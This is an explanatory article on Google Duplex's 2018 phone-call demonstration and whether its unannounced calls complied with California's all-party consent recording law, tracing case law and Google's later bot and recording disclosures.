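# Google Duplex and all-party consent call-recording laws (2018)

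## The Duplex demonstration and the question of consent

On 8 May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a computer system with a human-sounding voice, calling a hair salon and a restaurant. The staff who answered seemed not to know they were talking to a machine. About a dozen US states, including California, forbid recording many phone calls unless everyone on the line consents. Google would not say whether the staff had consented to being recorded.

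The episode raised the question of whether an automated caller must tell people that it is a machine (a bot disclosure) and the separate question of whether a caller must tell people that it is recording them (a recording notice). A caller can give either one without the other. For example, a caller who says "this call may be recorded" hasn't disclosed whether it is a machine. The consent laws deal only with recording, so they don't require a bot disclosure.

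### What Google played

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave the demonstration at I/O, the company's annual developer conference. He told the audience they would hear Google's assistant "actually calling a real salon to schedule an appointment for you", a statement Axios later examined in *What Google isn't telling us about its AI demo* (2018). In the salon recording, a woman answers "Hello, how can I help you?" and the synthetic voice asks for an appointment on behalf of "a client". In the restaurant recording, a woman answers "Hi, may I help you?" and the voice asks about a table. The San Mateo Daily Journal described the pauses, "ums" and "mmm-hmms" in the machine's speech, and the cheers for the demonstration.

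Neither recording, as Pichai played it, contained a bot disclosure or a recording notice. *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice*, a column in the trade magazine Speech Technology, noted that Duplex neither said "I'm a bot" nor used an earcon, a short sound that can mark a machine on the line. In *Google's human-like speaking AI will soon start booking restaurant, hair salon reservations*, Lee (2018) wrote that Duplex "jumped right into booking". The version that Google showed reporters that summer opened with both a bot disclosure and a recording notice. Scientific American thought it clear that the receptionists did not know they were talking to a machine. It based that judgment on how they sounded, though it is hard to listen to the conversations and conclude otherwise.

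Google built Duplex for three errands: reserving restaurant tables, booking hair appointments and asking businesses for their holiday hours. In *Google Duplex*, the announcement on Google's research blog, the engineers Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained that this narrow scope was deliberate. Duplex could sound natural only in small domains in which Google had trained it deeply, and it could not hold a general conversation. When a user asked the Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant, for an appointment, Duplex would place the call in the background. The user could not listen in or get at any recording afterwards, as Jeong pointed out in *No one knows how Google Duplex will work with eavesdropping laws*, a Verge article from the week of the demonstration.

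### How Duplex handles a call

When a restaurant employee says "OK for 4", speech recognition software first turns the sound into text. This is harder than transcribing what someone dictates to a phone, because people speak faster and less clearly to each other than to machines, and telephone lines add noise.

The text then goes to a recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to signals that unfold over time. It takes in a signal piece by piece and combines the results as it goes. For speech, each piece lasts 10 or 20 milliseconds, according to Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human*. Duplex's network also receives features of the audio itself, the history of the conversation, and facts about the errand, such as the service wanted and the time of day. This context is needed to resolve ambiguous phrases such as "OK for 4," which might mean four o'clock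 or four people, and the clue may be several sentences back. Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations, with a separate understanding model for each of the three errands.

The system used all this to produce a text reply, which speech synthesis read aloud. Duplex combined two methods of synthesis, one that joins ready-made units of sound and one that generates speech with neural networks. Google's engineers inserted "hmm"s and "uh"s where the software had to join badly matched sounds or signal that it was still working. People expect an instant answer after a simple "hello?", so in extreme cases Duplex skipped the neural network and used a faster approximation, which got the delay below a tenth of a second.

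Human operators at Google could also take part in the calls. When Duplex detected that a task was too hard, it signaled an operator, who could finish the call. While Google was training the system in a new domain, operators followed calls live and could change what it did. Lee saw an operator take over in a demonstration weeks after I/O. A reporter playing the restaurant told Duplex that the requested day was full and offered the next one, and the confused system soon passed the call to a person. The switch could be hard to hear. John Gruber (2018), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted a Wired journalist who had confused Duplex with questions about allergies and high chairs. Another voice came on and completed the booking, and she thought it was a machine until Google's representative corrected her. At the time, Google said that Duplex completed four out of five reservations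 without an operator's help.

Leviathan and Matias described a "fully automatic computer system" talking to real businesses in the calls that Google published in May. This description rules out a human operator taking over the calls, but leaves open whether one was listening.

### Where a recording comes in

Jeong wrote that Duplex must be recording the conversation to "hear" the other person at all. Many people assumed the same in 2018, but hearing a conversation is worth distinguishing from recording it.

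The steps above describe live processing, in which software converts sound to text and need not keep the sound after the call. The software must still hold each short piece of audio while analyzing it, and whether a recording law covers that temporary storage is a legal question with no obvious engineering answer. Google declined to tell Jeong whether Duplex made a recording when it ran, or whether the company would keep one.

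A company may want to keep recordings after calls end to check quality or train the next version of its system, and Duplex itself was trained on stored speech of some kind. A post on the law blog Internet & Technology Law also raised the question of consent for training data, since a developer must obtain the calls from somewhere. It suggested that Google may have had a right to collect them through its other voice services. Removing names from a recording protects the speakers' identities, but it does not show that they agreed to be recorded.

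If the recording was illegal, playing it in public could be a separate violation. Federal law and the law of almost every state prohibit disclosing the contents of an illegally recorded conversation, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*. Google played the recording to a conference hall and put it online, where it had drawn almost 1.5 million YouTube views by 18 May, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google loses some prestige over its suspect Duplex AI demo* (2018).

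Pichai played the demonstration calls at I/O, so someone had stored them. They therefore hardly raise the question of whether Duplex would still count as recording if it processed calls live and kept no audio. That question matters more for the product that Google meant to release.

### Whose consent the law requires

Suppose a customer phones a salon and records the call without telling the receptionist. Under one-party consent, the rule in federal law and in most states, this is legal because the customer is a participant and agreed to the recording. Under all-party consent, often called "two-party consent", the customer also needs the receptionist's agreement. Federal law sets the minimum, and states may be stricter. If the customer tells the receptionist about the recording and she keeps talking, the law generally presumes that she consents, even if she never says so. This is why call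 centers announce that calls may be recorded.

When a call crosses state lines, the Reporters Committee advises assuming that the stricter law applies. In its example, a reporter in Virginia, a one-party state, secretly records someone in Maryland, an all-party state. The reporter has broken no Virginia law but may be liable in Maryland. Courts have split on whether the applicable law depends on the location of the recording device or of the person being recorded.

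Now put Duplex in the customer's place. Jeong asked who counts as a "party" when the person who wanted the haircut is not on the line. In a one-party state the answer could matter a good deal, because somebody's consent has to do the work, and the candidates are an absent user and a company operating a machine. In an all-party state it matters less. The receptionist is a party on any reading, and the dispute is about whether anyone asked her. (California's statute adds a condition, that the communication be "confidential", which opens an argument of its own.)

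Published lists of the all-party states differ. The Reporters Committee counts about eleven that mainly follow the rule: California, Delaware, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania and Washington. It lists Connecticut and Nevada separately because they require everyone's consent for phone calls but not for conversations in person. The list of twelve that Jeong reprinted from early coverage of Duplex omits Michigan from these eleven and adds Connecticut and Nevada. *Wiretap Laws in the United States*, by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, lists the same twelve plus Oregon. According to the Reporters Committee, Oregon requires everyone's consent only for conversations in person, so it does not belong on a list about phone calls.

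The law is unclear in Delaware and Michigan. Delaware has two conflicting statutes, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Delaware* (2019) explains. The wiretapping law allows recording with one party's consent, while a privacy law requires everyone's. A federal court held in *United States v. Vespe* (1975) that even under the privacy law, people may record conversations in which they take part. Because both statutes carry criminal penalties, the guide recommends obeying the stricter one.

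Michigan's statute forbids using a device to "eavesdrop" on a conversation without the consent of all parties. According to the Digital Media Law Project, a Michigan appeals court in *Sullivan v. Gray* (1982) read "eavesdrop" to mean listening in on other people's conversations, so a participant may record without the others' consent. Butzel Long, a law firm that has litigated the statute for news organizations, notes that lower courts in Michigan have long followed this reading and that the state's highest court has not ruled on it. Under this reading, whether Duplex could record without a salon's consent would depend on Jeong's question of whether Google is a participant in the call or a third party recording a conversation between its user and the salon.

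### The facts about the demonstration calls

The press first questioned whether the calls were genuine. Axios phoned more than two dozen salons and restaurants, and every one gave its name on answering, but neither business in Google's recordings did. Axios also heard no hair dryers or clattering plates in the recordings, and neither business asked for the customer's phone number. Axios asked Google to identify the two businesses and offered a written promise not to publish their names, but a spokeswoman declined. When Axios asked whether Google had edited the calls, she promised to check but had not answered more than a day later.

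Bloomberg's *Google's Duplex AI Robot Will Warn That Calls Are Recorded* gave a likely explanation for the missing names. A person familiar with the matter said that Google had edited some of the recordings to protect the identity of the businesses, which is a legitimate reason to cut them. Since a recording notice would normally come in the same opening seconds as the name, its absence from the audio doesn't quite prove that the staff never heard one. However, Google's later remarks make a deleted notice unlikely. A spokesperson told Jeong that the demonstration had used an early version and that the final one would notify people. Nick Fox, a Google vice president, told Lee that "at I/O we told part of a story" and that the company had not shown how it would put transparency into practice. Both remarks would be odd if the calls had contained a notice.

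Google's blog announcement included a separate audio clip of a third call, in which Duplex booked a meal for Leviathan and a colleague, Matan Kalman. A photograph at the bottom of the post showed the two at that meal. Gruber asked his Twitter followers whether anyone recognized the room. Twenty-two minutes later, a reader identified it as Hong's Gourmet, a Chinese restaurant in Saratoga, California. The reader had worked it out from the sign of the sushi restaurant next door, which was legible as a reflection in the glass of a picture on the wall.

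According to SiliconANGLE, a Mashable reporter asked the restaurant's manager whether Google had told him about the test in advance, and he said it had not. This is the best evidence that Google made at least one of its published calls to a business that did not expect it, and the business was in an all-party consent state. But this evidence concerns the meal in the photograph. Much of the coverage treated Hong's Gourmet as the restaurant that the audience heard at I/O, and nothing in Gruber's investigation shows that it was.

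PhoneArena's *Was the Google Duplex demo at Google I/O faked?* makes this slip, but its reporter also phoned Hong's Gourmet and spoke to a man named Victor, who confirmed that Google had called and made the reservation. Victor added that Google had told him it would keep the restaurant's name private. So Google did speak to the restaurant about publicity at some point, though PhoneArena does not say when. Victor's account is consistent with the manager's only if that conversation came after the booking.

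Much less is public about the two calls on stage. Google never told Axios which businesses it had called, so nobody outside the company could establish which state they were in or which consent law protected the people who answered. Bloomberg reported later in May that Google had still not said whether the businesses knew they were speaking to a bot or being recorded. Google also did not explain what else, if anything, it had cut. Scott Huffman, the vice president of engineering for the Assistant, came closest to conceding a problem in June, when he said the demonstration "maybe made it look a little too polished", in remarks that Gruber quoted.

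Google's silence let critics argue that it had either recorded the call unlawfully or weakened its demonstration by warning the employee. Android Authority repeated Vanity Fair's point that lawful recording in California would have required asking the employee beforehand. An employee who had just agreed to be recorded for a Google test would no longer be an unsuspecting receptionist, and the demonstration would lose much of its force. The Loop's *Playing detective, hunting down the truth about that Google Duplex restaurant* guessed that Google had staged the call with the restaurant's permission, but the manager's statement to Mashable counts against this for Hong's Gourmet. Google might also have called without warning and later asked for permission to use the audio, which would fit everything the restaurant's staff are on record as saying, but all-party laws require consent before the recording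 starts.

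## Whether unannounced Duplex calls broke California law

Whether the calls were legal depends on the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which the Legislature passed in 1967 to replace a one-party consent rule with an all-party one. Two of its provisions matter most for a recorded booking call. The California Penal Code's *Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to record a "confidential communication" with an electronic device unless every party consents. That wording has been in place since January 2017. The California Penal Code's *Section 632.7* (2023) applies to calls on cellphones and cordless phones, whether or not the conversation is confidential.

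Google may have broken California law because it kept audio of its calls, apparently including one to a restaurant in Saratoga, California, and seems not to have asked the people who answered for permission. Everett Monroe, who teaches privacy law at the University of San Francisco, told Jeong that California courts have read "recording" to include almost any kind of recording, with "no exception for short term, temporary recording". If he is right, even a version of Duplex that deleted the audio within seconds could be illegal.

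Internet and Technology Law's *The Dangers of Training Neural Networks with Phone Calls* argued that a salon or restaurant is unlikely to expect a booking call to be confidential, which would take the call outside section 632. The post added that Google might have obtained permission beforehand. In a TechCrunch interview that Gruber quoted, technology lawyer Mason Kortz suggested another way the calls might be legal. He said carefully designed software might extract the features it needs from the sound without keeping the original, so that nobody could recreate the recording.

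Consent would make any recording legal under both sections, since they forbid only recording without it. But Google never said that it had consent. The other arguments in its favor are less straightforward.

### Whether Duplex made a recording

Kortz's argument could help defend only the product Google planned to release, not the stored demonstration calls. TechCrunch's Devin Coldewey wrote that it would hold only if outsiders could verify the process and no Google employee, police officer or hacker had any chance of getting at the data.

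Google's explanation did not meet that condition. At a press demonstration in New York in June 2018, the company said it recorded Duplex's calls so that human operators could listen back, annotate the conversation and mark the system's mistakes, according to Digital Trends' *Can I book a table for Thursday?*. The system must therefore have kept the audio of those calls. Duplex was announcing the recording by then, so this doesn't prove what Google did with its earlier, unannounced calls. However, the same article describes operators annotating restaurant calls from the first stage of training, which would be hard to do without some record of them.

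Section 632 also forbids using an electronic device to "eavesdrop upon" a confidential communication. California judges have long objected to an "unannounced second auditor", whether a person or a machine. A Duplex operator who silently followed a call live might therefore have broken the law even if the call was not recorded.

Suppose Google had built what Kortz described. Monroe would still have the better of the argument on the text of the statute. Section 632 has exceptions for public utilities, for phone systems inside jails and prisons, and for hearing aids, but none for short-lived copies. The exception for hearing aids is suggestive, since a hearing aid keeps nothing and the Legislature still thought it needed one. (It may have been thinking of the ban on amplifying devices, though, which sits beside the ban on recorders.)

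A later ruling, in the case that most resembles Duplex, also favored Monroe's view. In *Gruber v. Yelp Inc* (2020), Yelp's sales staff had phoned Eric Gruber, who ran a small law firm, at least a dozen times between 2014 and 2016 to sell him advertising. Yelp recorded every outgoing sales call without telling the person called, but captured only its own employee's voice. The trial judge found this lawful. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the act forbids recording a communication "in whole or part" without everyone's consent. It noted that Yelp's staff had restated Gruber's words on the recordings.

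On that reasoning, Google could not have avoided the law by deleting the receptionist's half of the call and keeping Duplex's, which would repeat back times and names in much the same way. But Yelp stored its files, so the court didn't decide whether a fraction of a second of sound in a computer's memory is a recording, and that part of the disagreement between Monroe and Kortz remains open.

### Whether a booking is confidential

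Under section 632(c), a communication is confidential when the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it confined to the parties, unless the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded". California's appeal courts disagreed for years about what this meant. The California Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), holding that a conversation is confidential if a party has an objectively reasonable expectation that nobody is overhearing or recording it.

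This test weakens the argument that a booking is too mundane to protect, which relies on the everyday meaning of "confidential". Under Flanagan, a call is confidential if the person who answered could reasonably assume that it was not being recorded, even if the information exchanged is as ordinary as whether a table is free at seven. The court added that the act protects telephone conversations from secret recording "regardless of the content of the conversation", a line that the California Court of Appeal repeated in the Yelp case. People who phone a bank or an airline have learned to expect a recording, but a receptionist who takes a call from what sounds like a customer has much less reason to expect one.

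Google could still have argued that the calls were not confidential, because a salon's front desk is not private and customers can hear the employee's half of the conversation. Federal trial judges also still consider the content of a conversation when they apply Flanagan, despite what the California Supreme Court said about content. In *Swarts v. Home Depot*, one such judge found no expectation of confidentiality in an online chat where a customer had asked about products and pending orders.

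Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reached the opposite conclusion in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025). ConverseNow supplies an AI assistant that takes phone orders for restaurants, and Eliza Taylor had unknowingly used it to order from a Domino's. The company argued that "there is no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston noted that Taylor had also given her name, address and credit card details, and held that she had adequately alleged that the call was confidential.

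A Duplex booking is closer to the Home Depot chat, because the receptionist mostly gives out opening times and free slots, and any personal details belong to the customer, who isn't on the call. A judge or jury who gave weight to content could therefore side with Google, but the staff have the better argument on Flanagan's wording.

### Which phone the staff answered

Section 632.7 avoids the whole argument about confidentiality, if it applies. The Legislature added it in 1992 because radio scanners could pick up cellular and cordless calls, and lawmakers feared that section 632 did not protect conversations that anyone with a scanner could overhear. The new section lists five pairings of phones:

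- two cellphones
- a cellphone and a landline
- two cordless phones
- a cordless phone and a landline
- a cordless phone and a cellphone

The list does not include calls between two landlines. A salon that uses a cordless handset could therefore have more protection than one that uses a corded phone.

At the time of Google's demonstration, courts had not settled whether section 632.7 applied to a caller who recorded their own conversation or only to outsiders who intercepted it. The California Supreme Court decided the question in *Smith v. LoanMe, Inc.* (2021). The case arose from a call in October 2015, when an employee of the lender LoanMe phoned a number that a borrower had supplied. Her husband, Jeremiah Smith, answered on what he said was a cordless phone and told the employee she was not home. LoanMe recorded the 18-second call and sounded a beep three seconds in, but its employee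 never mentioned a recording.

Smith sued on behalf of everyone in California whom the company had recorded in this way. The trial judge listened to the call and ruled that the beep had given Smith enough notice. In 2019 the appeals court ruled for LoanMe on a much broader ground, without deciding whether the beep was enough. It reasoned that the section applies only to third parties, because people on a call always agree to receive each other's words and so can never "receive" a communication without consent.

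If that ruling had stood, Google would have had a complete defense under section 632.7, provided that it counted as a participant. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in April 2021. It interpreted the consent requirement as applying to the recording, and "intercepts or receives" as only describing how someone comes to hear the call. It compared the statute to a rule that punishes anyone who, without the court's permission, receives a jury summons and fails to appear. The permission in that rule applies to failing to appear, not to receiving the summons. Legislators in 1992 had also wanted to close a gap between landlines and newer phones, and exempting participants would have left much of it open.

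The court applied this reading to a call from 2015, so Google could not have relied on the earlier uncertainty for its calls in 2018. It sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether Smith had consented by staying on the line after the beep. The Duplex calls that Google played had no beep.

Google's best defense under section 632.7 is that Duplex's end of the call was not a phone, and support for it came only in June 2026. That month a federal magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled for Papa John's and its call-center operator in *Guerra v. Papa John's*. She held that the section requires one of the listed types of phone at both ends of a call (Daily Journal, *Federal judge limits California call-recording law to traditional phones*, 2026). She also held that a computer making calls over the internet, such as a laptop plugged into a network cable, is not one of them.

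Duplex is software on Google's computers, so this reasoning would probably take its calls outside the section. But a federal magistrate judge's ruling does not bind California courts, and in the Yelp case the California Court of Appeal refused to assume that internet calling falls outside the list. Although Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) welcomed the Papa John's decision, it advises companies to treat the argument as a backup defense and keep telling callers about recordings.

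### What one call could cost

If Duplex calls a California salon to book a haircut and stores the audio without giving notice of the recording or getting permission, whether it breaks California law depends on the type of phone the salon uses and on how a court resolves the open questions.

| Phone in the salon | Court finds the call confidential | Court finds it not confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Landline | Violation of section 632 | No violation |
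| Cordless, and Duplex's end counts as a landline telephone | Violation of section 632.7 | Violation of section 632.7 |
| Cordless, and Duplex's end does not count | Violation of section 632, unless its exception for radio applies | No violation |

The last row is odd because it could leave a receptionist on a cordless phone without protection under either section, even though lawmakers wrote section 632.7 for cordless phones. Section 632 excludes communications by radio, which cordless handsets use. In the LoanMe case, the California Supreme Court left open whether that exclusion covers cordless and cellular calls, though some federal judges have applied section 632 to cellphones. The receptionist would be unprotected if the exclusion does cover cordless calls and Judge Beeler is also right.

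If a call violated either section, the criminal fine for a first offense is up to $2,500, and a court can also impose jail time. The person recorded can also sue under section 637.2, which GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) reproduces in its newest form, for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater, even if they lost nothing. A receptionist who took one haircut booking has probably lost nothing, so she would claim the $5,000. For 100 such calls, with one violation each, the civil total would be $500,000.

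That sum is trivial for Google, and prosecution was unlikely. Gruber thought a violation would be "a bit of an embarrassment" and would not send anyone to prison. Because the sum applies to each call, it matters more for a service that makes millions of them.

California amended section 637.2 in 2026, but the change would not help an automated caller. SB 690, which the governor signed on 30 September and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, stops private lawsuits over certain tracking tools on websites and apps and leaves those cases to the state's attorney general. According to Venable's *State Quick Hits California Privacy Law Update* (2026), the bill does not limit claims under the wiretapping and call-recording sections.

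### Calls from another state

Placing the calls from computers outside California would not have helped Google much if the salon was in the state. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied section 632 to calls between a brokerage's branch in Georgia, where one party's consent is enough, and the firm's clients in California. The court applied the law only to future calls, so the brokerage was not liable for its past ones, but later companies had notice of the rule.

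The brokerage had objected that an employee in Georgia could not know where a caller was, and the court replied that the employee could ask. Google would not have needed to ask, because Duplex calls businesses that take bookings, and their addresses are known. It was therefore practical for Google to exclude states with all-party consent laws. During the conference, a spokesperson told Jeong that Duplex would not launch in some states because of these laws, but Google did not confirm this when she asked again.

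Kearney protects people in California. It doesn't settle what happens when a company in California records a salon in a one-party state.

### Whether Google was a party to the call

Jeong's question of who counts as a "party" hardly matters under section 632. It defines "person" to include a corporation, and California courts have held since the 1970s that a participant needs the other side's consent to record, just as an outsider does.

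Whether Google counts as the caller matters a great deal under section 631, CIPA's wiretapping provision, which among other things forbids learning the contents of a call in transit without everyone's consent. Courts exempt the parties to the call, reasoning that each party knows the other is listening. As in Michigan, Google would therefore benefit from being treated as the caller.

Most of the recent lawsuits over AI on the telephone depend on this exemption. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) describes *Ambriz v. Google*, in which people who had phoned the customer-service lines of companies such as a home-improvement chain and a mobile network sued over the Google call-center software those companies used, a different product from Duplex. Google said that it was not an unauthorized third party. ZwillGen describes two tests that judges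 have used to decide this. Under the first, a software supplier is an outsider if it uses the calls for its own purposes, and under the second, looser test, it is an outsider if it could do so. In February 2025 the judge chose the looser test and let the case proceed. Judge Illston did the same in the ConverseNow case that August.

If Google counted as an outsider to Duplex's calls, it would fail even the stricter test, because its staff annotated calls to improve the product. But Google has a much stronger claim to be a party than it did in Ambriz, where customers had phoned a business that had bought its software from Google. With Duplex, Google placed the call, and nobody else was on its end of the line. ConverseNow made a similar argument, that customers were talking to its assistant and never reached Domino's. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that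 argument because the customers had dialed Domino's and thought they were speaking to it. A lawyer for the salon could argue that the receptionist was just as mistaken about who was on the line, though nobody had diverted her call.

Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so neither found that a company had broken the law. Plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025) contrasts *Ambriz* with a federal appeals ruling six months later, *Popa v. Microsoft*, which dismissed a claim over routine website tracking because it involved no actual harm. A receptionist whose only complaint was the recording might do better in state court, where Eric Gruber sued Yelp.

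The companies have fared better under federal law. Megan Lisota sued over AI software from the phone provider RingCentral that transcribed and analyzed calls to dental clinics. A judge in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* in January 2026 because the federal Wiretap Act exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). The judge treated the AI analysis as part of the service RingCentral sold. Lisota was allowed to try again, but the judge dismissed the case a second time in July, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*.

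The federal exception for communications providers would do little for Google in California, because section 632 has only a narrower exception for public utilities. A participant in a call hardly needs the exception under federal law anyway, since that law already lets one party record.

A newer case may test the reading of section 632.7 that would help Google most. In July 2026, a month after the Papa John's ruling, a Californian sued the voice-software company SoundHound in state court, alleging that its AI had secretly answered and transcribed her calls to restaurants. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that she relies on section 632.7 and so does not have to show that ordering food is confidential. If SoundHound argues that its servers are not telephones, a California judge will have to decide whether to follow Judge Beeler.

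## Google's spoken notice and whether it was enough

Google initially planned to avoid the all-party consent laws by not offering Duplex in states that had them. The day after the demonstration, Voicebot's *Google Duplex Won’t Be Available in These 12 States At Launch* (2018) listed California and eleven others, citing a Google employee. A lawful call in those states would have to open with a request for permission to record, which would be awkward and add friction, according to the article. Duplex would also disclose that it was a machine only if the other person asked.

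Within seven weeks Google had changed course, and Duplex was opening its demonstration calls by saying that it was a bot and that the call was being recorded. The recording notice probably made most of the recordings lawful. The bot disclosure worked less well, partly because many of the calls that staff thought were from Duplex came from human callers.

### How Google's position changed

On 10 May a spokesperson told The Verge that Google was designing Duplex "with disclosure built-in" and would make sure the system was "appropriately identified". That sounds like a promise to disclose only that the caller is a bot. In *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, Montgomery asked whether Google meant it would disclose the AI, the recording or something else, and Google declined to comment. The company said it did not yet know how the disclosure would sound.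 Huffman had suggested a version to Bloomberg in which Duplex called itself the Google assistant and mentioned a client, but did not mention recording.

According to Bloomberg, Google executives said at a staff meeting on 17 May that the bot would identify itself as the Google assistant and would tell people about the recording "in certain jurisdictions". Those were presumably the all-party states, so Google seems to have decided by then to operate in at least some of the places it had planned to skip.

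Reporters heard Google's spoken notice in late June, at a Thai restaurant in Manhattan and a hummus restaurant in Mountain View, California, where they took turns answering the phone as if they worked there.

### The two scripts

Google was testing several openings. In one, Duplex said it was calling to make a reservation and added, "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call." In another, it introduced itself as the Google Assistant, calling for a client, and said, "This automated call will be recorded." The Associated Press report *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) quotes both.

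Both scripts disclose the bot and the recording, but the first makes it clearer that the caller is a machine. Nobody is likely to mistake an "automated booking service" for a person. In the second, a receptionist who had never used Google's products might think "the Google Assistant" was a job title. The word "automated" would correct her, but it appears in the sentence about recording. If Google dropped that sentence wherever the law did not require it, the script would also lose its clearest sign that the caller is a machine.

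Accounts differ on whether Google dropped the recording notice in one-party states. Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* said that the notice played only in states that require one. Huffman told Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service* that Google would follow the law and standard industry practice, which the magazine took to mean that some calls might not mention recording. The magazine's reporter heard the notice in Manhattan, however, although New York requires only one party's consent. The Verge's *Google Duplex really works and testing begins this summer* (2018) reported that every variation its reporter heard in Mountain View mentioned recording. In March 2019, The Verge's *Google Duplex automated restaurant reservations expand to 43 US states* said that calls still began with both statements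 and made no exception for one-party states.

These accounts are compatible if Google could leave the notice out but seldom did. The demonstrations can't confirm this, because a company showing its product to the press has strong reason to use the fullest version of the notice.

### What happened when a reporter objected

Nakashima's report describes the best public test of the notice. An Associated Press reporter played a restaurant employee, and Duplex opened with the first script and asked for a table on Saturday the 30th. The reporter asked, "Uh, ok, but what if I don't want the call to be recorded?" Duplex answered that it would call back "on an unrecorded line". Within minutes a human operator phoned, completed the booking and said the restaurant would get no more Duplex calls.

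An employee could refuse to be recorded and still take the booking when a human called back, an option few call centers offer. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative on autonomous systems at the engineering body IEEE, said he was "deeply encouraged" by the upfront disclosure and hoped the human call-back would become the norm.

Although the reporter had objected only to being recorded, the operator took the restaurant off Duplex's list altogether. According to Nakashima, a business that opted out would also lose the updates Duplex made to its Google Maps details after checking them by phone.

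It was also an easy test, because the reporter knew what Duplex was, had come to test it and objected explicitly. In another demonstration, The Verge's reporter, playing a busy and irritable bartender, told Duplex that the kitchen would be closed at the requested time and only bar food would be available. Duplex should have passed the call to an operator, but it misunderstood, said "Oh I see. Bye, thank you" and hung up. An employee who mumbled an objection over the noise of a full bar might not have got the call-back that the Associated Press reporter got.

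### Whether staying on the line is consent

Duplex announced that it was recording but never asked for explicit consent. If the employee who answered kept talking, Google treated that as implied consent. In *Kearney*, the California Supreme Court said that a business can comply with section 632 by adequately advising everyone at the start of a call that it intends to record.

Google's notice fits that description well. Duplex gave it in ordinary words within its first few seconds of speech. The notice was also far more informative than the beep that a trial judge had accepted as notice in the LoanMe case.

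An employee who answers the phone speaks before Google can give its notice, usually with a greeting and the name of the business. If Google kept the audio from the moment she picked up, it recorded those words before she could have consented, and under the Yelp ruling, the law covers recordings of part of a conversation. A court might well decide that a notice straight after "hello" still comes at the outset. Google could also remove the doubt by deleting whatever came before the notice.

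A bigger weakness is that Duplex did not wait for a response to the notice. 9to5Google's *Google Duplex testing begins this summer as Google addresses criticism* (2018) observed that it went straight on to the date it wanted, without giving the business a chance to decline. The employee could interrupt, as the Associated Press reporter did. But asking about a date encouraged her to answer that question rather than respond to the notice, and neither script told her that she could have the same conversation unrecorded. She might reasonably have thought that her only alternative was to hang up on a customer.

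An employee who answers the phone can agree to the recording of her own voice, and if her job is to take bookings, she can probably agree on behalf of the business as well. She is less free to refuse than a private person, because her employer may lose a sale if she hangs up.

At first, the owner's choices could have filled that gap, because Google's early tests called only businesses that had agreed to take part. By February 2019, Google had switched the calls on by default in businesses' listing settings, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Auto Opting Businesses Into Google Assistant Calls Over Duplex* (2019). An owner who never opened those settings had not agreed to a recording, so consent depended entirely on the spoken notice. The Verge had already pointed out that businesses without online booking, which Duplex was built to call, were also the least likely to have registered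 with Google.

There is also reason to doubt that Google was testing whether people understood the notice. It had seen businesses hang up, and The Verge's reporter thought it was comparing versions of the disclosure to find which made people most comfortable staying on the line. A notice that people barely register might do well on that measure.

These objections probably wouldn't defeat Google's consent defense in the ordinary case, where an employee hears that Duplex will record the call and then takes the booking. They matter more if the employee didn't catch the notice or didn't know she could refuse.

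### When the caller was a person

Duplex reached its first users in November 2018, and VentureBeat recorded one of the calls. The voice said, "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded," but did not mention automation. Google appeared to have quietly weakened the bot disclosure it had shown in June.

Google said the caller was human. Operators handled some calls from start to finish as a "manual baseline", and only the automated calls included a notice that they were automated. The Verge's *Google is being vague with disclosure in early real-world Duplex calls* reported that Google thought "from Google" was enough when a person was speaking.

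If so, the opening was accurate. A human caller does not need to disclose automation but still needs consent to record in California, because all-party laws apply whoever is calling. Call centers have also used the phrase "may be recorded" for years. But the only sign of a human caller in the opening was the absence of the word "automated." An employee who did not know that Google's automated calls always included that word could not have told from the opening whether the caller was a person or a machine, and The Verge's writer could hardly tell the recording apart from Google's own samples of the machine.

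The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* reported the same confusion in May 2019. A waiter at Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California, took a call labeled "Google Assistant" on the caller ID. The caller had an Irish accent and, when asked, laughed and said he was not a robot. Google confirmed that he was a person in a call center. People placed the calls for three of the reporters' four successful bookings. A machine placed the fourth and introduced itself as Google's automated booking service.

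Google told the newspaper that about 25% of Duplex calls began with a human, and that a human stepped in on about 15% of the rest. The machine therefore handled about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). The company said it used people when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations or suspected the user was a spammer. But it used a human again at one Tibetan restaurant the day after booking a table there.

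In October 2020, Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* put the share of fully automated calls at 99% and said that "we always disclose" the automated system. This percentage may not cover the same kinds of calls as the earlier one. By 2020 Duplex was also phoning businesses to check their opening hours, and it had made more than three million updates to listings and just over a million bookings. Asking about opening hours is easier than booking a table, so some of the improvement probably came from the easier calls. Still, at 99%, an employee would rarely need to wonder whether the caller was a person.

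### The states Google left out

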